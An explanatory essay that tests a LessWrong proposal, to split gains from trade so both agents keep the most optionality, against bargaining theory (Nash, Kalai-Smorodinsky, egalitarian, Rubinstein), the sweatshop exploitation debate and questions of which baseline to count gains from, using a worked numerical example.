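# Sharing gains from trade between a stronger and a weaker agent so that both keep the most options

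## The proposal and the terms it uses

Two parties who trade usually have more between them than they would have had without the trade. Economists call the difference the gains from trade, or the surplus. Each party needs some of it to have a reason to agree, but this does not determine how much each gets. When one party is rich and can wait, and the other is poor and cannot, the rich one can usually take nearly all of the surplus.

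A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed that a stronger and a weaker agent divide their gains from trade so that together they keep the most optionality, meaning roughly the most that each can still go on to do. The commenter intended the rule for AI systems dealing with other agents and for employers dealing with poor workers. The comment stated the rule in two sentences and did not develop it.

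### A trade between unequal parties

Suppose a stronger party holds 900 units of goods and a weaker party holds 20. A unit can be anything either of them can spend, such as fuel, medicine or money. Together they have 920 units without a deal and 1,000 with one, because the weaker party can do some work that the stronger party can use. The surplus is therefore 80. If the weaker party gets x units of the surplus, where x is anywhere from 0 to 80, the stronger party ends with 980 − x and the weaker party with 20 + x.

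The weaker party is also ill and short of fuel, and needs 60 units to get treated and leave. It has 20, so x must be at least 40.

| x | Stronger party ends with | Weaker party ends with | Can the weaker party get treated and leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 979 | 21 | No |
| 40 | 940 | 60 | Yes |
| 79 | 901 | 99 | Yes |

Forty also happens to be exactly half of the surplus, which makes the even split look better than it is. If treatment and fuel had cost 80 units, half the surplus would have left the weaker party stranded.

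The disagreement point is what each party ends up with if they make no deal, here 900 and 20. A party's outside option is the best it can do without this particular partner. The example has no other partners within reach, so the outside options are also 900 and 20. If a second trader offered a deal that would leave the weaker party with 35 units, the weaker party would turn down any x below 15.

Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger part of the surplus. If the stronger party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the weaker party accepts any x above 0, because that leaves it with more than 20. The stronger party knows this and offers as little as it can, so x is close to 0. By the same reasoning, x is close to 80 if the weaker party makes the final offer. The surplus therefore goes to the party that can make its offer final, and wealth helps a great deal with that but isn't enough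 by itself. If the talks fail, the stronger party forgoes at most 80 out of a possible 980, about 8 per cent, while the weaker party forgoes up to 80 out of a possible 100 and stays ill, so it can hardly make a believable threat to walk away.

*Sharing the economic benefits*, part of a CORE Econ economics textbook, has a similar case. The owner of a polluting firm, Bunker, has an outside option of 60, and a Worker who lives in the town has one of 50. If Bunker moves first, it sets emissions so high that the Worker gets 51, one more than from leaving, and Bunker gets 169. If the Worker moves first, the Worker gets 159 and Bunker gets 61. The rules then change so that the townspeople can organise to take over the town government. The Worker would now get more by organising than by accepting if emissions are high (159 against 51), but less if they are moderate (80 against 110). Bunker foresees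 that high emissions would leave it with only 61, so it chooses moderate ones and both get 110.

In the second version, both sides' outside options stay the same, but the Worker gains one more possible action. It never takes that action, yet it ends up 59 units better off. This gives some support to the idea that options matter in bargaining even when a party doesn't use them. The weaker party with 20 units has no comparable reply to a bad offer.

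The same textbook case shows that equal holdings and equal gains are different things. CORE Econ uses the word rent for what a party gets above its outside option. At 110 each, the Worker's rent is 60 and Bunker's is 50. Their rents would be equal if the Worker got 105 and Bunker got 115. The two splits are close because the parties start nearly level. The difference is much larger when the parties start at 900 and 20. An x of 40 then gives them equal gains, but no x gives them equal holdings, since even the whole surplus would lift the weaker party only to 100.

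Units are also a poor guide to what a party can do. An x of 5 leaves the weaker party just as ill and stranded as before, even though its holdings grow by a quarter, which any ordinary account would count as a benefit.

### The argument about sweatshops

The proposal came out of a dispute about cheap labour. *Against Arguments For Exploitation*, which the user blackstampede posted on LessWrong around 2022, is a reply to people who defend moving factories or medical trials to poor countries for the lower wages. They accept that a factory harms the locals through long hours, accidents and lost local businesses, but they say it also brings jobs, slightly better pay and orders for local suppliers. They argue that the owner raises wages until people willingly take the work, and that because people take it willingly, the benefit must outweigh the harm.

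This reasoning is closely related to what philosophers call the nonworseness claim, that exploiting someone cannot be morally worse than having nothing to do with them if the transaction is voluntary, benefits both sides and harms no third party. Kates (2022) argues against this claim in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*.

The author of *Against Arguments For Exploitation* grants the defence as a toy model and objects to using it as more than very weak support for real factories. Exploitation, in the author's sense, is using someone for your own benefit in a way that does them some harm, even if they benefit more than they suffer. It runs along a spectrum from an ordinary job through soldiering to slavery. The author then picks out assumptions that the defence needs. One is that the locals choose freely, which is doubtful where the alternatives are subsistence farming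 or a local job that could vanish tomorrow. Another is that willingness shows benefit, though people willingly do plenty of things that harm them in the long run. The defence also takes it that a little help always beats none. Here the author describes self-taught software developers who took underpaid jobs early instead of studying for a degree. They now have families and bills, and cannot give up the income for long enough to go back. (The author suspects a further assumption, that market forces must be right because they are natural, but concedes that few people would own up to it.)

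The other half of the post is about incentives. A factory that came for cheap labour earns more while the area stays poor, so its owners have a reason to keep it poor, and their wealth gives them the means. According to the post, they could buy up and close rival employers, hold land that competitors need, or buy the workers' housing and raise the rent so that nobody can afford to quit. These tactics leave the wage on offer unchanged but reduce the workers' alternatives.

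Several readers pushed back, and the sharpest exchange was over free choice. One objected that nobody had forced the workers at gunpoint. This reader argued that if poor alternatives make a choice unfree, then every step from hunter-gatherer bands to industrial society was also unfree, because people gave up something they valued each time. The reader also doubted that anyone could define a free choice precisely, since it depends on what feels free or fair to people. In reply, blackstampede gave up any absolute notion of free choice but maintained that taking a factory job in the United States is a freer choice than taking one in a country with no other good options.

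Another reader argued that if the alternatives are that bad, adding a factory job gives people more choice. This is right if we only count options, and it holds at any wage. An offer of x = 1 also adds an option. To criticise low offers on grounds of optionality, we therefore need a stricter test than "the weaker party has more options than before".

### The comment that states the criterion

The criterion appears in one of the comments under *Against Arguments For Exploitation*, and the reasoning there has three steps.

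The commenter first tries to define freedom of choice physically, apparently in answer to the sceptic. On this definition, a choice is free to the degree that the chooser's internal state determines what happens outside. A brain's activity fluctuates in ways no outside observer can predict, and the brain filters those fluctuations into a decision. If the decision moves a rock, the brain's internal state has determined the rock's path, and the brain has "free agency" over the rock. Free agency does not require true randomness. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, have a lot of free agency on this account even when a deterministic program supplies the noise, because the model controls where the process ends up.

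Freedom in this sense comes in degrees, and circumstances can reduce it. An observer who knew everything would see the reduction in causal terms, as fewer of the paths that the brain's activity might take leading to outcomes the person wants. In the running example, the weaker party cannot get treatment with 20 units, whatever it decides, but with 60 units its own decision determines whether it gets treated and leaves.

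Two cases illustrate the idea. In the first, a person is alone on a planet, low on fuel and with an unknown disease, and no decision they make can overcome either problem. In the second, a person has the same problems but lives among people who hold the goods and services and have not found anything the person has offered acceptable in trade. The commenter says the second person's optionality is much lower than it would have been if the stronger agents around them had not collected the goods.

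The physical predicament is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what caused it and who could end it. Nobody caused the solitary person's predicament, and nobody can help. In the populated case, other people's earlier collecting is part of the cause, and one trade would be enough to end it. The commenter also compares the person's situation with a world in which the goods are still uncollected. The disagreement point is a different baseline, because it assumes that the stronger party already has its 900 units.

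The commenter says that any approach to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) that covers dealings between agents must specify how to distribute gains from trade so as to maximise the optionality of both agents. Taken literally, this is usually impossible. The surplus is fixed at 80, so giving more to one agent leaves less for the other, and both agents' optionality can't be maximised at once unless extra units have stopped adding to one agent's options. The commenter then puts the goal more carefully, as maximising "the combined optionality of both agents". This is possible in principle, once someone specifies how to combine them.

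The last step is the claim that maximising combined optionality minimises "externality-inducing exploitation of vulnerability". To exploit someone's vulnerability is to get better terms from them because they cannot reasonably refuse, as the stronger party does with an x close to 0. An externality is an effect of a trade on somebody who is not party to it. The commenter introduces this step with "in other words", as if it restated the previous one, and gives no argument for it. But it is a separate claim and could be false, because a division might leave two parties with the most combined optionality even though the weaker party accepted it only out of desperation.

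The commenter also looked for papers to cite and reported finding little, despite remembering good recent work in economic game theory. The only paper given was Montero's *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, which studies how players form coalitions when each coalition affects those outside it. In the model, a randomly chosen player makes each proposal. Montero shows that if any set of coalitions would profit from merging, the players reach an agreement without delay, but they may still fail to form a single coalition of everyone, so the outcome need not be efficient. The paper is relevant to the word "externality" in the commenter's last step, but it does not address optionality or how a strong party should share with a weak one.

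Another LessWrong post, *Gains from trade*, is closer to this subject because it deals with agents of very different power. It recommends that they put their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes by how much each agent wants them) on a common scale, add them, and both maximise the sum. This is a definite way to combine what the two agents want, but it leaves out what they are able to do.

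### What the commenter did not specify

Other people in the thread suggested rules that an employer could apply immediately. One imagined hiring in a country where wages are a tenth of those at home, and thought it right to pay perhaps 20 per cent of the home wage instead of 10 for the same work under the same conditions. If the worker's outside option is the local wage and the employer would otherwise hire at home, the surplus is 90 per cent of a home wage and the worker gets a ninth of it. In the running example, a ninth of the surplus of 80 is about 9, which would leave the weaker party with 29 units and no treatment. Another commenter wanted traders to make only deals that bring everyone up to a baseline of not suffering, which suggests an x of at least 40 in the example. The optionality criterion does not yet give a figure for x because it lacks four things.

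The proposal has no measure of optionality. Its account of free choice includes both how much an agent controls, whatever the results, and how many of its possible paths lead to results it wants. These can differ. For example, someone who can choose among fifty equally miserable jobs has a lot of control but few ways to get a result they want.

There is also no rule for combining the two parties' optionality into one number. The obvious method, counting each unit as one unit of optionality and adding the two parties' totals, can fail badly. The sum is 1,000 whatever x is, so the criterion gives no reason to reject an offer of next to nothing.

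The criterion also lacks a baseline. One reader's main complaint about the original post was this same omission of the question "compared to what?" The criterion could measure only the options each party has after the trade, or it could measure how many each has gained. Measuring gains requires choosing whether to count from the disagreement point, where the weaker party has 20 units, or from the world of uncollected goods, where it might have had a good deal more.

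The commenter did not settle whose optionality counts. The wording covers "both agents in the trade", but the harm to be minimised includes externalities, which fall on other people. For example, a factory owner and a worker could agree on a wage that leaves both with a wide range of options while the owner buys up the other employers in town. The neighbours would then have fewer jobs to choose from, but their lost options would not be counted.

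## How bargaining theory divides a surplus between unequal parties

Economists have exact rules for dividing a surplus. Each rule takes the outcomes that two parties could agree on and their disagreement point, which is what each gets if they don't agree, and picks one outcome, called a bargaining solution. The rules use utility where the LessWrong commenter wanted to use optionality, but they still fill two of the gaps in the optionality proposal. They specify how to combine the two parties' interests, and they measure gains from the disagreement point.

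### Nash's solution

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) how much two rational people should expect to gain from a chance to bargain. He assumed that they know each other's preferences, that they bargain equally well, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

Nash took his notion of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who based it on choices between gambles. Suppose a person is indifferent between 30 units for certain and a coin toss that pays either 80 or nothing. The utility of 30 units then lies halfway between the utilities of 0 and 80. This person is risk-averse, because they value the coin toss at only 30 units, although it pays 40 on average. Like temperature, utility in this sense has no natural unit, so we can't use it to compare how strongly two people want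 something.

Four conditions, or axioms, then determine the rule:

- Pareto optimality: no other available outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same.
- Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would agree on an outcome, and some of the other outcomes then become unavailable, they still agree on it.

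Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains in utility:

(stronger party's utility − its utility at disagreement) × (weaker party's utility − its utility at disagreement)

The proof starts by choosing units of utility, which are arbitrary, so that disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the agreement with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No available agreement can then be worth more than 2 in total. If one were, the parties could mix a small chance of it into their agreement and raise the product above 1. We then compare this with a larger, symmetric problem in which every division of a total of 2 is available. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require that each party gets 1 there. Removing the extra outcomes restores the original problem, and by independence the parties still agree on 1 each.

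In the running example, suppose utility is linear in units, so an extra unit is worth the same to a party however many it already has. The product of the gains is then (80 − x) × x, which is 79 at x = 1 and 700 at x = 10, and peaks at 1,600 when x = 40. The weaker party gets 40 units, just enough to get treated and leave. Nash reached the same result for money, with both bargainers making the same profit.

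Equal treatment in Nash's sense doesn't always produce equal utility gains. In his own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his. This doesn't show that Bill did better, because multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would raise his gain to 50 without changing the trade.

### Bargaining power and patience

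Symmetry is the axiom that fits unequal parties worst. In a survey of the field, Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes what happens if we drop symmetry and keep the other three. The result is a family of weighted Nash solutions, which raise each party's gain to a power before multiplying:

(stronger party's gain)^(1 − p) × (weaker party's gain)^p

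Here p is the weaker party's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. With linear utility the rule gives x = 80p, so a party with a tenth of the bargaining power gets 8 units. At p = 0 the weaker party gets nothing, which is roughly what happens when the stronger party can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Some value of p fits any division, so the weighted solution explains nothing until p is known from other evidence.

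Bargaining power can also affect whether the parties trade. *Co-Investment with Payoff-Sharing Mechanism for Cooperative Decision-Making in Network Design Games* (He, Censi and colleagues, 2025) models transport operators who invest jointly and share the returns. In its case study of Zurich and Winterthur, bargaining power strongly affected each operator's benefits and willingness to cooperate.

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers model, bargaining power comes from patience. The parties take turns proposing a division, one proposal per round, until one accepts the other's proposal. For example, each round of delay might take 1 per cent off the value of the surplus to the stronger party, but 10 per cent off its value to a weaker party who is ill.

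Each proposer offers just enough that the other party gains nothing by waiting. The stronger party therefore offers 90 per cent of what the weaker party would get by proposing a round later, and the weaker party offers 99 per cent of what the stronger party would get by doing the same. Only one pair of offers meets both conditions. It gives the weaker party about 6.6 units if the stronger party proposes first and about 7.3 if the weaker party does. If both lost 1 per cent a round, the division would be almost even.

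In this model, the other party accepts the first offer, so nobody waits. The split depends on how much each party would lose by waiting. The weaker party does badly, ending with about 27 units and no treatment, because it needs treatment soon.

Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the outcome of Rubinstein's model approaches Nash's solution as both parties lose less from delay. If one party remains more impatient than the other, the outcome approaches a weighted version of Nash's solution instead. With the losses above, the weaker party's weight would be about 0.09 and x would be about 7.

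### The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the independence axiom, and a numerical example shows why. Suppose each party could gain at most 100, and the best compromise gives them 75 each. New opportunities then let the second party gain at least as much as before for any given gain to the first. The parties can now have 100 for the first and 70 for the second, or nothing for the first and 100 for the second, or any mixture of these. Nash's rule picks 100 and 70, so the improvement in the second party's opportunities leaves it 5 worse off.

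Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with individual monotonicity, the condition that new opportunities can't hurt a party if they leave the other party's best possible gain unchanged. The resulting rule gives each party the same fraction of its own best possible gain. In the case above, both would go from 75 to about 77.

The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain in utility. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) derives it as one of a family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. It satisfies strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses when the set of possible agreements grows. But it is not scale invariant. If we double all of one party's utilities, the rule chooses an agreement that is worse for that party.

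We can use the egalitarian rule, then, only if we believe that one party's utility can be compared with another's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes the question of whether utilities can be compared as a basic division in bargaining theory. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, utilities are numbers without any meaning of their own, while under the egalitarian rule they are real quantities, such as what a person would be willing to pay.

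It is unclear whether optionality can be compared between parties. If it is a real quantity, such as a count of reachable outcomes, the comparison makes sense and Nash's scale invariance discards useful information. If its units are arbitrary, the result of any rule that adds or equalises optionality will depend on how those units are chosen.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Treutlein compares these rules for agents who want to compromise but can't communicate, and prefers Nash's. He disagrees with those who think the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is fairer because it gives more to a party with better possibilities. He thinks splitting gains equally only makes sense where the parties have a common currency worth the same to both. He also thinks Nash's rule has more support from models of actual haggling, such as Rubinstein's.

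### When a unit matters more to the poor

With linear utility, all three rules give x = 40 in the running example. Each party could gain at most 80 units, and every unit that one gives up goes to the other, so equal gains are also equal fractions of the best possible gain.

A unit is surely worth more to a party with 20 than to one with 900. Logarithmic utility is a common way to model this. It gives every doubling of a party's holdings the same value, so going from 20 units to 40 adds as much utility as going from 900 to 1,800. If the weaker party receives x units of an 80-unit surplus and the stronger party receives the rest, the weaker party's utility rises by ln((20 + x)/20) and the stronger party's by ln((980 − x)/900), where ln is the natural logarithm.

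Nash's rule chooses the x that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The product is 0.0645 × 0.693 = 0.0447 at x = 20 and 0.0435 × 1.099 = 0.0478 at x = 40. It peaks between them, at about x = 32, where it is 0.0520 × 0.956 = 0.0496.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses each party's best possible gain, which is ln(980/900) = 0.085 for the stronger party and ln(100/20) = 1.609 for the weaker one. At about x = 33, each party gets 60 per cent of its own best possible gain.

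For the egalitarian rule, we set the gains equal, so (980 − x)/900 = (20 + x)/20. This simplifies to 920x = 1,600, so x is about 1.7.

| Rule | Axiom of Nash's that it gives up | x if utility is linear | x if utility is logarithmic | Weaker party ends with, if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | None | 40 | about 32 | 52 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 40 | about 33 | 53 |
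| Egalitarian | Scale invariance | 40 | about 1.7 | 21.7 |

None of the logarithmic results is enough to pay for treatment. The egalitarian result is the most surprising, given its name. Equal gains in logarithmic utility mean equal percentage growth, so both parties end up 8.7 per cent richer and the stronger party still has 45 times as much as the weaker one. Because the weaker party values each unit so highly, a very small payment is enough to match the stronger party's gain. The egalitarian rule is based only on gains, and with the same logarithmic utilities, a rule based on the levels the parties end up with would raise x, as a later section discusses.

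Kalai's fixed ratios would allow a different answer. x is 40 if the weaker party's gain in logarithmic utility is about 25 times the stronger party's, but someone would have to justify that ratio.

Under Nash's rule the weaker party loses 8 units because it is more cautious than the stronger party about the amounts at stake. Both have the same utility function, but 80 units is four times what the weaker party has and less than a tenth of what the stronger party has. Suppose they are about to agree on x = 40, and each considers holding out for one more unit at some risk that the talks collapse. The stronger party would accept a risk of up to about 2.4 per cent, but the weaker party would accept only about 1.5 per cent, because it badly needs the 40 units it would lose in a collapse. The stronger party can therefore hold out for more. At x = 32 both would accept a risk of about 2 per cent,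 so neither has the advantage.

Kıbrıs gives a similar example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff that the candidate wants to keep high. If neither side minds risk, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate is risk-averse, the tariff falls to 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also lowers it, but only to 0.38.

A party can therefore gain by hiding how cautious it is. If the weaker party could convince the other that its utility was linear, it would get slightly more than 40 units under Nash's rule instead of 32. Hiding its caution would be hard if it were visibly ill and out of fuel.

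But risk aversion can improve a party's terms if the agreement itself might leave that party worse off than no deal, as Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. The other side then has to offer more to make the risk acceptable. A worker who fears accidents might therefore get better terms for dangerous work than a less fearful one, provided that having no job isn't even worse than having an accident.

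Later work also shows that the more cautious party doesn't always get less. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, found that the link between caution and weak bargaining is fragile under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008), in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, found that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff in Rubinstein's game. These results don't change the figure of 32, which follows from the numbers in the example.

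Logarithmic utility also misses thresholds, because it rises smoothly, whereas 60 units buy treatment and 59 don't. One reader commented on *Gains from trade* that people's utilities often have jumps of this kind, giving the example of someone who either has enough to pay off a loan shark or gets their legs broken.

Suppose that the weaker party cares only about treatment, that the stronger party's utility is linear, and that the parties can agree on a lottery, as Nash allowed. If the weaker party gets its 40 units with probability q, the product of the gains is q × (80 − 40q), which is largest at q = 1. Under Nash's rule, the weaker party is therefore certain to get the treatment. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it only a two-in-three chance, where both parties get two thirds of their best possible gain. If treatment and fuel cost 80 units instead of 60, Nash's rule would also give a two-in-three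 chance. Nash's rule can therefore favor a party with an urgent need, but it doesn't guarantee that the need is met.

These different answers could hinder a trade. If the stronger party insists on equal gains in logarithmic utility, it will claim about 78 units, and if the weaker party insists on equal gains in units, it will claim 40. Together they would claim about 118 units when only 80 are available. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists different notions of fairness among the challenges for cooperation between artificial agents.

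### Rewarding the better threat

In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite published a lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, about two musicians with adjoining flats and thin walls. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and both can practise only during the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone. If they can't agree, Luke would rather neither played than both played at once, while Matthew would rather both played.

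This gives Matthew the better threat, because if the talks fail he can keep playing, and Luke will suffer more from it than he does. Braithwaite's own rule for dividing the evenings gave Matthew 26 out of every 43 and Luke 17. Matthew gets the extra evenings because noise bothers him less, which is an odd reason to favor him.

Nash's 1950 assumptions exclude a case like this because each musician can affect the other without his consent. Nash extended the theory to threats in 1953. As Treutlein describes the extension, each party first chooses what it would do if talks failed, aiming to improve its bargaining position, and Nash's rule then applies from there. Treutlein shows that this can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own interests without bargaining. Factory owners who buy up rival employers, as in the sweatshop dispute, similarly worsen the workers' disagreement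 point.

Amartya Sen made the moral objection in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Where there is unemployment, workers may agree to dreadful wages and conditions because they might starve without a contract. Bargaining may well lead to this agreement, but that does not make it a good outcome. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls discussed Braithwaite's musicians and denied that dividing gains according to threat advantage is a principle of justice. He thought it lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

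The usual reply is that Nash never claimed to judge outcomes. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can be read either as a description of what negotiators will do, which is how Nash meant it, or as the sort of advice an arbitrator gives. Nash does write of "fair bargains", but he means agreements that two rational people of equal skill would expect to reach.

On the descriptive reading, the reply succeeds. A theory that predicts low wages for desperate workers does not approve of them. (In the running example the prediction of 32 or 40 units may even be too generous, because Nash's rule assumes equal bargaining skill.)

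An arbitrator can't use the same defence, because an arbitrator recommends an outcome. A practical arbitrator has to respect threats to some extent, since neither side will sign an agreement that leaves it below its disagreement point. But in the example this only requires that x is not negative, which is no reason to recommend 32 over 40. The optionality proposal is also a recommendation, about how a stronger agent should divide the gains, so it needs a direct answer to Sen and Rawls if its baseline is the disagreement point.

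Another reason these rules can't meet the moral objection as they stand is that they ignore how the stronger party got its 900 units, which the LessWrong commenter thought mattered. According to Kıbrıs, all of the rules give the same result for any two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point, however else they differ. It therefore makes no difference whether the stronger party made the units, found them or took them from the weaker party the day before.

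### The slug and the galaxy

Most bargaining theorists imagine parties of roughly similar size. In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong instead imagined a bargain between the New Republic, which rules a galaxy, and a slug that owns perhaps one leaf. If we put both parties' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and weight them equally, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's output will go to pleasing the slug. Armstrong thought this was wrong, partly because the Republic represents countless individuals, and that a powerful party would never accept it.

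His alternative measures what each party has to offer the other. A party's utility is 0 if there is no deal and 1 if it gets complete control over the other's decisions. The Republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, while the slug would gain a galaxy from controlling the Republic, but the scale counts each gain as one point. Both parties then maximise the sum of their utilities. The Republic gets nearly everything it wants, because giving it the leaf adds as much to the sum as giving the slug a galaxy.

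We can apply this to the running example by assuming that control over the other party would give either party all 1,000 units. The stronger party would then gain 100 units and the weaker party 980. With linear utility, each unit adds 1/100 of a point if it goes to the stronger party and 1/980 if it goes to the weaker one. The sum is therefore largest when the stronger party has everything, including the 20 units that the weaker party started with. With logarithmic utility the result is less extreme, and x is about 6.

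Readers of the post found the same problem. If two agents have linear utility and one owns slightly more, that one takes everything. One reader pointed out that the richer agent should therefore refuse a gift that helps both agents but helps the poorer one more, because the gift would make it the poorer agent and it would lose everything. Another reader expected agents to change their own utility functions, or to seek out victims, so that the rule would transfer resources to them.

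Armstrong accepted that a party could lose from a deal under his rule, and said one could restrict the rule to deals from which nobody loses. In the linear version of the example, this would mean x = 0. But he preferred the unrestricted rule, because an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet is as likely to be on the winning side as the losing one, and maximising the sum gives it more on average than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would.

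This argument requires agents to know very little about how they compare with the partners they are likely to meet. As one reader replied, most agents have a fair idea of this. The slug does, and so does a worker facing a factory owner. Treutlein rejects Armstrong's rule because it does not guarantee that everyone gains. He also sees nothing special about maximising a sum, since any efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

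Still, Armstrong was right that a rule which ignores power may never get used. If the stronger party has to agree to the rule, it may refuse one that gives half the galaxy to the slug, and then the rule wouldn't help the slug.

### Side payments and geometric averages

Sometimes the parties can increase the surplus before they divide it. In the LessWrong post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob split 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for 10 million dollars. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give them 50 each, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with 500 million dollars.

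This is wasteful, because Alice's tokens would be worth another 500 million dollars to Bob. If Bob can pay her, he should take all 100 tokens and give her part of the money, a transfer called a side payment. The post proposes that the parties first maximize the total and then split it equally, so that each gets 500 million dollars. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give the same result if both parties value money linearly and have enough of it to make the payments.

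Some commenters disagreed that an equal split was fair. One noted that if Alice could also get 10 million dollars a token, she and Bob would again end up with 500 million each, so the equal split gives Bob no credit for his much better exchange rate. The author replied that Bob's rate was luck and that both parties were equally necessary to the deal, but that if Bob had paid to acquire the rate, he should get his costs back before they split the rest. Another reader thought a purely rational Alice should not expect more than a dollar, the most she could get by cashing in every token herself.

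Side payments help an optionality criterion because they let the stronger party increase the weaker party's options by giving up whatever it needs least. If it has spare fuel that it would never use, the stronger party may lose almost nothing by giving the weaker party enough to escape.

But money is an unreliable measure of who needs something more. The author treats willingness to pay as evidence of how much people value things, and admits that this assumes everyone has enough money to express their preferences. The weaker party in the running example has 20 units, so it can't outbid anyone for treatment that costs more than that, even if the treatment would save its life and the other bidder only wants a spare dose.

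The word "geometric" in the post's title refers partly to the geometric average, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Maximising the geometric average of two gains is therefore the same as maximising their product, which is Nash's rule. Weighted Nash solutions maximise a weighted geometric average.

In the linear version of the running example, the arithmetic average of the gains is 40 whatever x is. The geometric average is 0 at x = 0, about 9 at x = 1, about 26 at x = 10 and 40 at x = 40. It is 0 whenever one party gets nothing, however much the other gains. A criterion that used the geometric average of optionality would therefore count heavily against an offer of one unit.

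## The baseline from which gains are counted

A rule for dividing gains needs a baseline. Bargaining theorists use the disagreement point, which in the running example is 900 units for the stronger party and 20 for the weaker. Suppose that before the two met, the stronger party collected 30 units of nearby supplies that the weaker party would otherwise have had. Without that collecting, the stronger party would hold 870 units and the weaker party 50. Their total would still be 920 without a deal and 1,000 with one, so the surplus is still 80. If each party gains half the surplus over these holdings, the stronger ends with 910 and the weaker with 90. Since the weaker party has only 20, x has to be 70 instead of 40. Of those 70 units, 30 replace the supplies and 40 are its half of the surplus.

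The same change raises x by 30 or more under every rule, if we treat 870 and 50 as though they were the disagreement point:

| Rule | x counted from 900 and 20 | x counted from 870 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian, linear utility | 40 | 70 |
| Nash, logarithmic utility | about 32 | about 65 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, logarithmic utility | about 33 | about 66 |
| Egalitarian, logarithmic utility | about 1.7 | about 34 |

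With logarithmic utility, switching from Nash's rule to the egalitarian one lowers x by about 30, so the baseline matters about as much here as the rule.

The stronger party can still accept an x of 70, because 910 is better than the 900 it would have without a deal. If it had taken more, say 50 units, the fairer holdings would be 850 and 70, and equal gains would require an x of 90. The stronger party would then end with 890, so it would do better to refuse. A fairer baseline can therefore guide a party that wants to share, but a selfish party would reject the resulting terms if the earlier taking was large.

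### Four possible baselines

Apart from the disagreement point and the world without the earlier taking, we could count from what each party would have if they had never met, or from a minimum that everyone is owed. With linear utility and equal gains, the four baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Stronger party starts from | Weaker party starts from | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if talks fail now | 900 | 20 | 40 |
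| What each would have if they had never met | 900 | 50 | 55 |
| What each would have without the earlier taking | 870 | 50 | 70 |
| A minimum of 60 units for everyone | 860 | 60 | 80 |

Neither party will sign a deal that leaves it worse off than if talks failed now, so that outcome is a practical baseline. It also helps to tell offers from threats. *Gains from trade* suggests that an offer improves on the default outcome while a threat makes it worse, and that in simple trades the default is clear, since each party goes home with its own goods. But this baseline takes for granted who owns what, and it lets a party improve its terms by acting before the talks begin. A reader of the post noticed the second problem and wanted the default to be the situation before any move that affects the bargain.

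With the never-met baseline, we check whether dealing with someone has left you worse off than if they had not been there. This is hard to calculate because each party would have had the same 30 units of supplies if the other had been absent. Calculating each baseline with the other party absent gives 900 and 50. These add up to 950, more than the two could have held together without a deal, so only 50 units of the gains are left to divide.

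A baseline in which the stronger party had not already taken the supplies comes closest to the LessWrong commenter's comparison of a stranded person's situation with a world of uncollected goods. It avoids rewarding the stronger party for getting there first. But it is hard to know what would have happened instead. The weaker party might never have found the supplies, or somebody else might have taken them first. It is also unclear how far back to look for earlier takings.

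A guaranteed minimum, such as the baseline of not suffering suggested in the LessWrong thread, can be set without knowing any history. But if we count equal gains from the 60 units that the weaker party needs, x is 80 and the stronger party gains nothing, so it has no reason to trade. If we instead treat the minimum as a floor and require only that x is at least 40, the stronger party can gain up to 40 units. Either way, someone has to explain why the duty to provide the minimum falls on whoever trades with the needy person, while people who avoid the needy escape it.

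### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the fullest argument for correcting the baseline in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to derive morality from a bargain between rational people who each pursue their own interests, which only works if the bargain starts from an acceptable position. Hubin and Lambeth point out in *Providing for Rights* (1988) that if the bargain starts from people's actual situations, earlier predation can make it rational to accept an agreement that nobody would call just.

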